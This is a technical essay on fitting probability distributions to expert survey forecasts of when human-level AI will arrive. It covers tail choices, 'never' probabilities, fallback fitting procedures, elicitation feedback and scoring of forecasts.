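| Half-Cauchy, which has a very long tail | 70% | 74% |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 70% | 77% |
| Lognormal, spread 2 | 68% | 69% |

Changing the base moves A's probability by only two percentage points, but changing the lognormal's spread from 1 to 2 moves B's by eight, even though all these curves match B's three answers. The choice of base therefore has some of the influence that the choice of a fixed family like the gamma had, but only between and beyond the stated points.

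### Adamczewski's interpolation curves

The splines applied to ESPAI are harder to describe because their formula is secret. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with what he calls flexible distributions, which he developed over several years and says are based on interpolation theory. They match three or more stated points exactly while keeping a simple, smooth shape. The user can set a lower bound, an upper bound, both or neither.

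The mathematical and algorithmic details are proprietary. Anyone can try the curves on the website MakeDistribution, and the fitted CDFs from the 2023 survey are public. The open-source analysis code calls a paid service, but it comes with stored copies of all the responses it needs, so other researchers can rerun the analysis for free.

Outsiders can check that each published curve passes through its respondent's answers and never falls. They could also fit a PCHIP curve to the same answers and see how far the two differ. But they can't inspect the rules that set the curve's shape between the points and in the tails. The published fits don't show how the method would treat an unusual answer that nobody gave in 2023, and fitting new data would require the paid service. This matters because AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds.

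A public method would be preferable for a widely cited survey unless the proprietary one is clearly better. Adamczewski doesn't compare the proprietary method with other exact-fitting curves, such as monotone cubics, which have been public since 1980. His curves may well have smoother densities.

### Forecasts that people draw

An analyst has to interpolate less when the forecaster supplies more of the curve. Decision analysts have long interpolated by hand. According to *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, they commonly draw a curve through an expert's quantiles and then replace it with a few discrete values, which cuts off the tails.

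*Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* (2020), on the online forum LessWrong, asked people to post a whole probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive. Fourteen people did so, using Elicit, then a forecasting tool from the research organisation Ought. They entered probabilities in bins, such as 50% before 2050. The scale ran from the start of 2021 to the start of 2100, with a separate entry for anything later, including "never".

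When a forecaster assigns probabilities to bins, adding them up from the earliest bin onwards gives the CDF at each boundary. The analyst can then join those points with any of the splines above. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Underlying Distribution of Binned Continuous Data* (2023) does this with monotone cubics and tests it on normal and gamma distributions divided into 3, 5 and 10 bins. The choice of spline has little effect on the curve if the forecaster fills in many narrow bins, but with a single wide bin it matters as much as it does for an ESPAI respondent's answers.

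Participants in the thread could see their own curves and one another's, which exposed some oddities. One forecast put more probability on the next few years than on any later period of the same length. A commenter argued that current evidence was against such an early date and suggested moving the peak. Another participant's link led to a uniform distribution, apparently by mistake.

The researcher Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would be enough, probably between 2024 and 2037, and a 75% chance that AI would need breakthroughs. For the second case he wanted a uniform distribution over the century, with 15% left for after 2100. Elicit smoothed his bins, so the curve he posted tapered off towards 2100. He noticed this only when someone recomputed the forecast without the smoothing. He found the flat version slightly odd too, particularly its arbitrary stop at 2100, and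 preferred to replace the flat part with another participant's curve.

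## What happens after the last stated point, and what if the answer is "never"?

Respondent A's answers put 10% of the probability after year 50 but don't specify how it is spread over later dates. Some curves that match all three answers reach a 99% probability of HLMI after 74 years, while others take more than 5,000. A may also think that HLMI might never happen, in which case part of that 10% doesn't belong to any date. An ordinary CDF can't represent this belief, and most timeline surveys don't ask about it.

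### Fitting a tail to the two outermost points

The usual way to continue a curve past the last stated point is to attach the tail of a standard distribution. The *distfromq* package takes its tails from location-scale families, in which every curve is a shifted and stretched copy of one standard curve. If z(p) is the standard curve's quantile function, the tail's quantile function is

Q(p) = a + b · z(p)

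where a is the location and b the scale. With two unknowns, the analyst needs two stated points, (t₁, p₁) and (t₂, p₂). Writing the equation for each and subtracting removes a, which gives

b = (t₂ − t₁) / (z(p₂) − z(p₁)) and a = t₂ − b · z(p₂).

The package uses the two latest stated points for the upper tail and the two earliest for the lower tail. Each tail passes through the outermost stated point on its side, so it contains exactly the probability that the respondent left beyond that point.

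A's two latest points are 50% at year 20 and 90% at year 50. With a normal tail, z is 0 and 1.282 at those points, so a is 20 and b is 30 / 1.282 = 23.4. The 99% date is then 20 + 23.4 · 2.326, or about 74 years. For a lognormal tail, the same calculation on the logarithms of the dates gives 106 years. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has far more probability at the extremes. Its z is 3.08 at 90% and 31.8 at 99%, so the 99% date is about 330 years.

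| Curve for A | 99% date | Chance of a date after year 100 | Probability by year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tails | 74 years | 0.03% | 5.2% |
| J-QPD | 85 years | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Lognormal tails | 106 years | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Log metalog | 122 years | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Cauchy tails | 330 years | 3.9% | 8.0% |

For comparison, the gamma curve through A's first two answers reaches 99% at about 95 years. The large figures in the last column are misleading because the normal and Cauchy tails put most of that probability on dates before the survey.

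Even a single family can produce very different tails. The J-QPD contains the normal quantile function, which Hadlock and Bickel replaced with the logistic or Cauchy one in a generalised version described by Perepolkin and colleagues. All three versions match A's answers, but the 99% point is 85 years with the normal, 99 with the logistic and about 5,200 with the Cauchy.

Adding stated points in the middle of a distribution can still leave its tail poorly determined. An example in the *distfromq* documentation gives the package nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, of a known lognormal distribution. The true 99% quantile is 175. Lognormal tails recover this value, but normal tails give 152 and Cauchy tails give 449.

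B's forecast is much more sensitive. The curves below all match B's answers, apart from rounding:

| Curve for B | 99% date |
|---|---|
| Normal tail | 351 years |
| Two lognormals, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 456 years |
| Lognormal tail | 1,650 years |
| Cauchy tail | 1,930 years |
| J-QPD | 2,140 years |
| QFlex curve with two positive weights | about 860,000 years |

The J-QPD has one of the shortest tails for A and one of the longest for B, so an analyst can't label a family "short-tailed" in general. The QFlex figure is absurd as a belief, although its curve looked fine at years 50 and 200.

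### Summaries that depend on the tail

The mean is the statistic that depends most on the tail, and for a forecast like A's it mostly reflects which tail was chosen. If A's curve follows straight lines up to year 50, the mean waiting time is about 25 years with a normal upper tail and 27 with a lognormal one. With a Cauchy tail it is infinite, because the probability of very late dates falls too slowly.

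The choice of curve affects the probability of late dates. Across the five curves in A's table, the chance that HLMI takes more than a century ranges from 0.03% to 3.9%. The choice also affects very early dates, where it may matter more because people make plans for next year. The three of those curves that start at the survey date put A's chance of HLMI in the first year between 0.3% and 1.0%, a range of more than a factor of three.

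The choice of tail doesn't affect the median if the respondent stated it, as everyone in the fixed-probabilities framing does. In the fixed-years framing, the median can lie beyond the last stated point, where it depends on the assumed tail. Suppose a respondent's answers equal the FAOL medians, which are 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. An upper tail fitted through the last two points puts the median at 57 years if the tail is Cauchy, 100 if it is normal and 229 if it is lognormal.

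Here the Cauchy tail gives the earliest date. On a Cauchy curve, the 2% point is about five times as far from the median as the 10% point, so most of the distance from the 2% point to the median is covered by the time the curve reaches 10%. For this respondent, a headline such as "50% by 2123" would depend on the choice of tail as much as A's 99% date does.

### A curve that levels off below 100%

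All the tails so far eventually reach 100%. To allow for "never", the analyst can write

F(t) = (1 − π) · G(t)

where π is the "never" probability and G is an ordinary CDF for the date, on the assumption that the event happens at some point. F rises towards 1 − π and stays below it. The Forecasting Research Institute's two-part question has nearly this form, except that its first part asks about a deadline of 2100.

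Statisticians call such an F improper or defective. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) argues that the distinction is only terminological, since F becomes an ordinary distribution once infinity counts as a possible date. In medical statistics, the formula dates back to Berkson and Gage (1952). *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) presents it as a mixture of cured patients, who will never have the event, and uncured patients, who will. In a medical study, π is a share of the patients, so data on many of them can help estimate it. Because HLMI is a single event, π is instead one person's degree of belief, and the analyst has to ask that person for it.

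A's answers put tight limits on π. Dividing each stated probability by 1 − π gives the values that G must have:

| "Never" probability π | G at year 5 | G at year 20 | G at year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 51.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 52.6% | 94.7% |
| 8% | 10.9% | 54.3% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 55.6% | 100% |

With π at 5%, A has 5 percentage points left for all the years after 50. With π at 10%, G must reach 100% by year 50, so HLMI either arrives within 50 years or never does. It is hard to imagine anyone believing that. Above 10% there is no solution. In general, π can't exceed 100% minus the last stated probability.

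A "never" probability also shortens the rest of the tail. If the analyst fits a lognormal tail to G, G reaches 99% at about year 76 when π is 5%, compared with year 106 when π is zero. F no longer has a 99% date or a finite mean, because it never gets above 95%, but its median is still year 20.

People may find π hard to judge directly, so an interviewer could instead ask A, "If HLMI has not arrived within 50 years, how likely is it never to arrive?" The answer should equal π / (1 − F(50)), which is 20% when π is 2%, 50% when π is 5% and 80% when π is 8%. Someone who finds 80% far too high has a reason to lower π or move the 90% date.

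### How many experts think "never"?

The best direct evidence comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a May 2024 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues. It asked every respondent how likely it is that no AI system with subjective experience will ever exist. Among the 520 AI researchers who answered, the median was 10% and the mean 28.67%. At least a quarter answered 50% or higher. The US public was more doubtful, with a median of 25% and a mean of 37.07%.

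These numbers probably overstate the probability of "never" for a milestone like HLMI, because a researcher can expect machines to do every task and still think, on philosophical grounds, that no machine will feel anything. But the numbers still show that many experts give "never" a substantial probability when asked.

The same researchers' dates are hard to reconcile with those answers. At least half of the researchers gave "never" a probability of 10% or more. Above 10%, they have no 90% date, and at exactly 10%, it is the latest date they consider possible. Yet in the fixed-probabilities framing, where half of the sample had to name a 90% date and could not enter "never", 239 researchers gave a usable one. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made forecasts in this framing earlier and less reliable.

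Their fitted curves show the conflict more clearly. The average of the researchers' CDFs shouldn't rise above about 71%, which is 100% minus their average "never" probability. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the average curve reaches 85% by 2150 and 90% by 2200. In the fixed-years framing, where a respondent could give a low probability for 2100, it reaches 73% and 76%. The comparison is rough because some respondents answered the "never" question but have no fitted curve, but the 14-point gap by 2150 in the fixed-probabilities framing is too large to ignore.

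Two older surveys allowed for "never" but left it out of their results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on 170 respondents, who could tick a "never" box instead of giving a date for high-level machine intelligence. According to the results page at PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2 people ticked the box for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. So about 21 people thought the probability would reach 50% but never 90%, which puts π, their probability of "never", between 10% and 50%.

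The averages on that page exclude the "never" clicks, so the median 90% date of 2075 describes only people who thought there was such a date. Including the others would have been easy, because a median depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" is later than any year. If everyone else gave a date, counting the 28 people who clicked "never" would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of the dates.

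The survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) had no "never" box, and the researchers treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and some confirmed in the comments that they meant it. All 15 did so for systems able to do 99% of human tasks, but only 5 did for systems able to do 50%. The researchers discarded these answers before fitting gamma curves, so the curves leave out the most sceptical views, especially at the 99% level.

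### What a fitted curve does with "never"

ESPAI's analysts kept answers of "never" and coded them as 100 million years. Suppose A had typed "never" for the 90% date. As with B, the least-squares gamma curve would match the first two answers and miss the third, reaching 90% at about year 52. Someone who denies that HLMI will ever be 90% likely would therefore get almost the same curve as A's original answers, which put 90% within 50 years.

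Curves that match every answer go wrong in the opposite direction. A J-QPD through 5 years, 20 years and 100 million years, where the last figure is the code for "never", has a 75% date of about 41,000 years. With one million years as the code, the 75% date would be about 3,800 years. The choice of code hardly affects the gamma, but it strongly affects the forecast from an exact method. An analyst who switches to an exact method should therefore stop coding "never" as a date and use π, which in this example lies between 10% and 50%.

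Zhang and colleagues suspect that forcing every gamma curve to reach 100% helped make their pooled curve too steep. Their advice to read its far tail with caution seems right, but for respondents who think the answer could be "never", the problem starts much earlier, as the year-52 example shows.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

In the fixed-years framing, respondents can answer 0% or 100%, and Adamczewski notes that many did. At least half gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50 years. More than a quarter gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople within 50 years.

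Taken literally, an answer of 0% within 10 years means that the curve can't begin before year 10. But a person who thinks the chance is 0.4% may well enter 0 too. For the respondent with the median FAOL answers, a lognormal tail through the 2% and 10% points gives 0.4% by year 10, which rounds to 0%, and has its median at 229 years. If the analyst instead makes year 10 a strict lower bound and measures the lognormal from there, the median rises to about 409 years.

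Analysts often replace the zero with a small number when a method, such as the metalog, can't accept 0%, but this can give worse results. With 1% in place of this respondent's 0%, the three-term log metalog is valid but has a median of about 17,600 years. With 0.5%, there is no valid curve. Treating the 0% as "less than half a percent" and fitting only the other two points is much safer, provided the analyst then checks that the curve is below 0.5% at year 10.

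Taken literally, an answer of 100% sets an upper bound on the date of the event and makes π zero. If the respondent only meant "almost certainly", the curve needs a tail after the stated date, but the answer gives no information about how long that tail should be.

Some surveys define 0% and 100% for respondents. Dreksler and colleagues told theirs that 0% means certainty that something is not the case or will never occur, and 100% means certainty that it is the case or will occur. This supports reading those answers literally, though people may still round.

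The respondents who gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years must also give it 0% at every earlier date, so their curves could start rising in year 51 or stay at zero forever. Dropping these respondents would bias the results towards early dates. An analyst can keep them at 0% up to year 50, but any probability after that is a guess.

### Where the curve begins

Most timeline curves start at zero on the survey date. For A, however, normal and Cauchy tails put 4.4% and 7.6% of the probability, respectively, before that date. Cutting off that part and rescaling the rest means the curve no longer matches A's answers. With the normal tail, the probability by year 5 drops from 10% to 5.9%, and the probability by year 20 drops from 50% to 47.7%. Moving the 4.4% to the survey date keeps the match but implies that A thinks HLMI may already exist. Using the logarithms of the dates, as the log metalog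 does, avoids both problems.

A start at zero suits HLMI, which nobody could reasonably have thought existed at the time of the 2023 survey, but it doesn't suit every milestone. In the survey on subjective experience, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system already had it in 2024, and the mean was 12%. The form for the other half of the sample accepted years as early as 1950. For a question like this, the analyst needs a third quantity, the probability α that the event has already happened:

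F(t) = α + (1 − α − π) · G(t)

With the researchers' mean answers, α is about 12% and π about 29%, which leaves 59% for all future dates together.

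## How are the extra parameters chosen and the fit checked?

Allowing for the possibility that the event never happens, or that it already has, adds two parameters to a respondent's curve. Mixtures and splines can add many more. The respondent gives only three answers, so the analyst has to choose some parameters that the answers don't determine. A close fit can't justify those choices, because many others fit just as well. The analyst can get better evidence by checking the curve against something left out of the fit, such as a fourth answer or the respondent's reaction to the finished curve.

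### Counting parameters against answers

A curve with fewer parameters than answers usually leaves residuals, the gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. According to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), least squares has become the usual way to keep these gaps small. The remaining residuals show how well the curve fits each answer. A least-squares gamma misses each of A's answers by about half a percentage point, but misses B's 90% answer by about ten points.

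A flexible enough family with three parameters matches all three answers exactly, so the residuals are zero and can't be used to check whether the family is right. A J-QPD would have matched A's answers perfectly whatever A believed about the years in between.

With more than three parameters, infinitely many settings can match the three answers, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. A four-term metalog leaves one parameter free, a mixture of two lognormals leaves two, and a mixture of three skew-normals leaves eight.

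Analysts can easily undercount the parameters. If an analyst raises the lower bound from 0 to 4 years to make B's metalog valid, the bound now counts as a parameter too, even though it isn't in the list of coefficients.

### Why AIC and BIC have little to work with

Statisticians often choose between models with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for each parameter. *Log-symmetric quantile regression models* (2020) gives the three usual ones. Here ℓ is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit), p the number of parameters and n the number of observations, and the model with the lowest value wins:

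- AIC = −2ℓ + 2p
- BIC = −2ℓ + p · ln n
- AICc = AIC + 2p(p + 1) / (n − p − 1), a correction to AIC

AICc is unusable with three answers. For a two-parameter curve, the correction divides by zero. For a three-parameter curve, it equals −24, which makes the total parameter penalty −18 and so favors the more complex curve. *The multivariate tail-inflated normal distribution and its application in finance* (2020) notes that BIC, known as the stricter criterion, is stricter than AIC only when n is above 7. At n = 3, the penalty per parameter is 1.1 for BIC and 2 for AIC. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) explains that the standard derivations of AIC and BIC assume a large sample.

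A deeper difficulty is that the three answers have no obvious likelihood, because they are points on one curve rather than random observations. The analyst can create a likelihood by assuming that each stated probability is the respondent's real belief plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Then −2ℓ is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², plus a constant. AIC favours a three-parameter curve that fits exactly over the gamma if the gamma's sum of squared residuals is more than 2σ².

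This happens for A only if σ is below about 0.6 percentage points, and for B if σ is below about 7 points. Any value in between gives A a gamma and B something more flexible, which seems sensible. But the analyst had to supply σ. It can't be estimated from the residuals, because a curve that fits exactly has zero residuals, which makes its estimated σ zero and its likelihood infinite.

Significance tests fail for a similar reason. A test of whether the generalised gamma improves on the ordinary gamma compares the improvement in fit with the scatter left around the generalised gamma. With three parameters, the generalised gamma fits the three answers exactly, so there is no scatter to measure.

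Adding respondents doesn't solve the problem if each of them gets a separate curve. A thousand people give 3,000 answers, but fitting a gamma distribution to each person takes 2,000 parameters, and fitting a three-parameter curve takes 3,000. The ratio of answers to parameters is the same for a survey of any size, and it improves only if the analyst assumes that respondents' curves have something in common, such as the shape of their tails.

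BIC also assumes that a "true model" exists. According to *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022), Winkler disputed this for expert judgment in 1967. He argued that an expert's density is only adequate for the time being, and that there is no true density to elicit.

Extra terms can reveal a second peak when data are plentiful, but not when the data are only three answers from B. Faber (2021), in *Metalog Distributions in R*, fits metalogs to the weights of 3,474 steelhead trout. With more terms, a second peak appears in the density, and it has a natural explanation because some of the fish had returned from the ocean once and others twice.

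### Rules for choosing among exact fits

The simplest rule is to use as few terms as possible. SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) says that three to six terms give a smooth curve. The analyst can stop at three terms for A, but B needs a fourth, and the rule doesn't determine that term's coefficient, a₄.

Picking the smallest change that works, −0.7, would be a mistake because it is at the edge of the valid range. At that edge, the quantile function is almost flat at one point, so the density has a spike there. The resulting curve puts five percentage points of B's probability into less than a week, just after year 10.

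The lasso, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients, has the same problem here. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* uses it to discourage overfitting when turning stated quantiles into a distribution. For B, the valid exact fit with the smallest coefficients is again the one with the spike.

Another rule is to require the density to have a single peak. This rules out both of B's two-scenario mixtures. After the peak the density can only fall, so B's probability by year 40 must be at least the 55% that straight lines give, but it can still be as high as about 90%. Under the same rule, A's probability by year 30 can be anywhere from 63% to about 90%.

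Assuming a symmetric curve and asking the expert for extra judgments still doesn't determine the tails. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows that a normal curve, a Cauchy curve and one with intermediate tails could all fit the same five judgments, allowing for the expert's imprecision.

Penalizing roughness or distance from a base curve selects a single curve, but the result depends on the penalty settings, the time scale and the base. Alternatively, the analyst can use a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible curve before the analyst sees the expert's answers. The analyst then rules out the curves that don't match those answers. This leaves a range of curves, which shows the remaining uncertainty better than a single curve does, though the width of the range depends on the prior.

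All these rules add assumptions about what the respondent believes. A rule is easier to defend if the respondent could disagree with it. For example, an interviewer can ask B whether they expect the chance per year to peak once and then fade, but can't usefully ask whether λ should be 0.01 or 0.03.

### A sequence of fallback curves

The researchers behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used a different approach, which was to try several families in a fixed order. Their pre-analysis plan specified gamma curves, but they dropped these as too inflexible. For each respondent, they accepted the first curve that came close enough:

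| Step | Curve | Test | Forecasts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metalog with a lower bound of 0 | Every date within 1 year | 812 (66.4%) |
| 2 | J-QPD, for fixed-probabilities answers only | Every date within 1 year | 18 (1.5%) |
| 3 | Mixture of three skew-normals | Every probability within 0.01 | 90 (7.4%) |
| 4 | Shifted lognormal | Every date within 1 year | 194 (15.9%) |
| – | No curve accepted | | 109 (8.9%) |

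A skew-normal is a normal curve with an extra parameter that makes it lopsided. The researchers fitted the mixture by minimising squared differences in probability, and the shifted lognormal by minimising squared differences in years.

Before fitting any curves, they removed years of 9999 or later, probabilities that fell over time, and respondents with fewer than three valid answers. They excluded the 109 respondents without an accepted curve from every analysis that needed one.

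This is a clear improvement on giving everyone a gamma, and the supplement reports the procedure in enough detail for others to criticise it.

### What the order does

The counts don't show which families fit best, because each family was tried only on the forecasts that earlier ones failed to match. In the fixed-probabilities framing, 599 people gave a 90% date, and a J-QPD could have matched nearly all of their forecasts, but it was used for 18 because the metalog was tried first.

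The order in which the program tries the distributions can also make the results jump. Suppose it finds no acceptable metalog for B's answers of 10, 15 and 200 years and moves on to the J-QPD, which has a 75% date of 52 years. If B then changes the median from 15 to 17 years, the metalog becomes valid and the program uses it instead, giving a 75% date of about 49 years. The 75% date has moved earlier even though B moved the median later. If the program had used the J-QPD both times, the 75% date would have moved later, to about 55 years.

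Only 90 of the 393 forecasts that reached the third step, the mixture, passed. Yet a mixture of three skew-normals can match any fixed-years answers that never fall over time. For example, the analyst can centre a narrow component near the first date so that the right share falls on each side, put a second between the second and third dates, and put a third after the last date. So when the mixture failed on a fixed-years forecast, a solution existed but the search didn't find it.

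In the fixed-probabilities framing, the likely culprit is a repeated date, which no smooth CDF can match to within 0.01.

### Two kinds of tolerance

A one-year tolerance allows a larger error in probability where the curve is steeper. B's probability rises by an average of 8 percentage points a year between years 10 and 15, so a one-year error there corresponds to about 0.08 in probability, eight times the 0.01 tolerance used for the mixture. Between years 15 and 200, the probability takes nearly five years on average to rise by one percentage point, so the one-year tolerance is stricter than the 0.01 tolerance.

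The year test works worse for very short and very long timelines. If a respondent gives 1, 2 and 3 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, a curve that puts all the probability at year 2 passes, although it gives 0% at year 1 and 100% at year 3. A curve that reaches 90% in year 502 fails if the respondent's 90% date is 500 years away, although hardly anyone would notice the difference.

The least-squares gamma for A would have passed both tests, because it is within a year of each stated date and within 0.01 of each stated probability. By the researchers' own standard, then, a gamma would have been good enough for some respondents, though they were right that it can't match every one.

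The tolerance can also affect which family is fitted to a respondent's answers. No three-term metalog passes exactly through B's answers, but a valid one passes through 9.2, 15.7 and 200 years, all within a year of B's answers. It is unclear whether the program would find it. Faber, whose package the researchers used, describes a search that starts with ordinary least squares and tries a constrained linear program if the result is invalid.

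### Who was left out

If the 109 excluded respondents had typical views, leaving them out would do little harm. The published averages suggest otherwise. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave probabilities for 2034 and 2100, so the averages of their raw answers should nearly equal the averages of curves that match those answers:

| Average probability | Researchers, stated | Researchers, fitted | Public, stated | Public, fitted |
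|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2034 | 34.0% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| By 2100 | 61.1% | 65.9% | 57.6% | 64.0% |

All four fitted averages are higher than the averages of the stated answers, and the gap for 2100 is about five points for researchers and six for the public. The accepted curves are too close to the stated answers to explain gaps that large, so most of the difference must come from leaving out the people who have no curve, who were evidently more sceptical than the rest.

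One likely group is respondents who answered 0% for all three dates. The metalog can't accept a probability of 0% as an input, and a shifted lognormal can't reach 0% at three different dates. In the fixed-probabilities framing, removing answers of year 9999 or later would also have removed sceptics, since that form had no "never" option.

Using a monotone cubic as the last fallback would have avoided most of these exclusions, because it works with answers of 0% and needs no search. When analysts have to exclude people, they should at least compare the raw answers of those they kept and those they dropped.

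### Checking residuals and densities

Each unit hides different errors, so it makes sense to report residuals in both years and percentage points. This takes no extra work once the curve exists. It also helps to publish the answers alongside the curves. *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs Regarding the Treatment of Ovine Footrot?* published both in its supplement. Its normal curves couldn't follow every participant's answers, but readers can see each misfit.

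A curve that passes exactly through a respondent's answers has no residuals, so the analyst has to look at its density. With thousands of respondents there are too many plots to inspect by eye, but a program can count the peaks, measure the longest stretch of almost zero density, and find intervals where most of the probability falls close to one end. B's J-QPD would fail the last check because it puts most of the first decade's probability in that decade's final year.

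A warning of this kind identifies forecasts where a second family would give different results, so the analyst can fit that family too and report both results. It doesn't prove that the curve is wrong, since B may really expect nothing before year 9.

### Asking for one more answer

A fourth answer properly tests an exact curve if the analyst leaves that answer out of the fit. How informative the test is depends on the respondent. Suppose the interviewer asks A for the 75% date. The J-QPD, log metalog and Myerson curve all put it at 33 or 34 years, while the straight lines put it at 39. A would probably say "35", which would count against the straight lines but wouldn't distinguish between the other three.

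For B, the same question is much more useful:

| Curve through B's three answers | 75% date |
|---|---|
| QFlex curve | 33 years |
| Myerson | 44 years |
| J-QPD | 52 years |
| Mixture, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 78 years |
| Mixture, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 106 years |
| Straight lines | 131 years |

Even a rough reply such as "about a century" would eliminate most of these.

Holding back one of a survey's three existing answers doesn't give the analyst the same information. A curve fitted to the other two answers can have only two free parameters, so predicting the third is a fair test of the gamma, but not of the three-parameter curve the analyst wants to use.

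Clinical researchers have checked fitted curves by asking real experts spare questions. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, asked 15 specialists six questions each about two treatments for a rare childhood disease of the blood vessels. The answers to the first four determined the curves. The other two asked for a best guess and a cautious estimate of the remission rate on the newer drug, which the researchers could compare with the values implied by the fitted curves.

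Hampson and colleagues report that the inconsistencies "were not that great", but give no figures. If the mismatch had been large, the specialists would have been prompted to reconsider their first four answers. They were asked only two spare questions, to avoid tiring them. Fatigue is also a concern for ESPAI's long FAOL block.

A mismatch is hard to interpret because it may come from the choice of curve or from the respondent's answers. If B gives 15 years for 50% and then 14 years for 75%, no curve can fit both answers. Smaller inconsistencies can produce the same kind of mismatch as a badly chosen family of curves.

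Apart from the discouraging study of 6,864 expert estimates, there is little published evidence on how well fitted curves predict answers that weren't used to fit them. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) made a smaller comparison, fitting beta curves, which run from 0 to 1, to either two or three judgments from the same experts. The fits to two judgments gave wider probability intervals. This shows that the number of judgments can affect the result, but some of the difference may come from the different methods used for the two fits.

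Metaculus forecasts could provide a larger test. An analyst could take only the 10%, 50% and 90% dates from each user's full curve, rebuild the curve with several methods, and measure how far each result is from the original. But the original curves are often sums of logistic components, which would favor methods based on the logistic distribution.

### Showing the curve to the expert

ESPAI respondents never saw their fitted curves, but interviewers commonly show experts theirs. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes two tools, SHELF and MATCH, that draw the curve as soon as the expert answers, and reports that earlier work found this feedback beneficial.

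In Hampson's study, each specialist met a statistician, who showed them the densities and summaries such as 90% intervals. The specialists could change their answers until the curves looked right, and all 15 found a combination they accepted. In *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, Alhussain and Oakley (2017) include feedback at several stages, partly to find out whether the expert accepts the chosen family of distributions.

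Experts sometimes reject the fitted curve. *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention* describes a panel that judged how large an improvement in autism symptoms must be to matter clinically. The group agreed on a 33% chance that this threshold was 3.5 or less, a 45% chance that it was 4 or less, and a 20% chance that it was above 4.75. When the members saw a curve fitted to those judgments, they agreed it did not reflect their opinions.

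In *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, a food safety panel provisionally gave an uncertain quantity a 5% chance of being below 2, a 25% chance of being below 4 and a 10% chance of being above 7. Of the families in MATCH, the normal fitted these judgments best, but the experts preferred a scaled beta with a 90% interval from 2.81 to 7.54. If that interval leaves 5% on each side, the curve they chose has its 5% point at 2.81 instead of the 2 they first gave.

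If people revise their answers after seeing what they imply, the original answers are not a perfect standard, which complicates the case for curves that match them exactly. This also suggests that a survey should ask respondents to approve the curve, and should save both their original and revised answers.

These examples show that feedback changes forecasts, but they don't show how large the average change is or whether the revised forecasts are closer to what people believe. Measuring that would require an experiment that randomly assigns experts to see a curve or not. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, call the practical value of such methods "extremely difficult and costly to evaluate".

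Feedback could also bias respondents. Falconer and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Seeing a smooth curve could have the same effect, and a busy respondent may accept any curve that looks reasonable. Showing two curves that both match the answers, in random order, would reduce this risk and give the analyst information about the shape. For B, the two curves could be a J-QPD and a mixture with a second wave.

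Feedback is rare in large surveys because interviews are expensive. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials. More than half used some version of SHELF, and 22 reported training the experts beforehand. Interviewing thousands of AI researchers this way would be impractical, but an online form can draw a curve for each of them, as Metaculus does for its forecasters.

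### Scoring against outcomes

Curves can be compared by how well they forecast once the outcomes are known. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI answers on 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry. He judged that 10 of these had become feasible. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

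Levermore needed a probability for 5.5 years after the survey, which nobody had stated. He took the nearest lower stated probability and used 10% if the first date was still ahead. If the median answers were 5 years for 10% and 10 years for 50%, for instance, he counted the forecast as 10%. He expected a fitted curve to be fairer. Applying two curves to the answers and outcomes he lists gives these scores:

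| Probability at 5.5 years taken from | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Levermore's rounding | 0.213 |
| Straight lines between the stated points | 0.216 |
| J-QPD | 0.218 |

The scores are nearly the same, and the most elaborate method scores worst. In Levermore's tests, making every forecast 1.2 times earlier or later raised the score by 0.03 or 0.04, several times the effect of the choice of curve. His judgments about which tasks were already feasible also matter more than the curve. If he had judged that AI could already beat people at Angry Birds, the J-QPD's score would have improved by 0.02. He put the number of feasible tasks at anywhere from 7 to 15, so these data can't show which curve is better.

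Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score to evaluate whole forecast curves on 88 resolved AI questions with numerical answers. This score adds up the squared gap between the forecast CDF and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. Metaculus users draw their own curves, but for ESPAI the score would partly measure the analyst's choices in fitting the curves.

More outcomes would reduce the noise but not remove this confusion. If researchers generally predict dates that are too late, a curve that moves probability earlier will score better even when it misrepresents their beliefs. HLMI itself will provide only one outcome, shared by every respondent.

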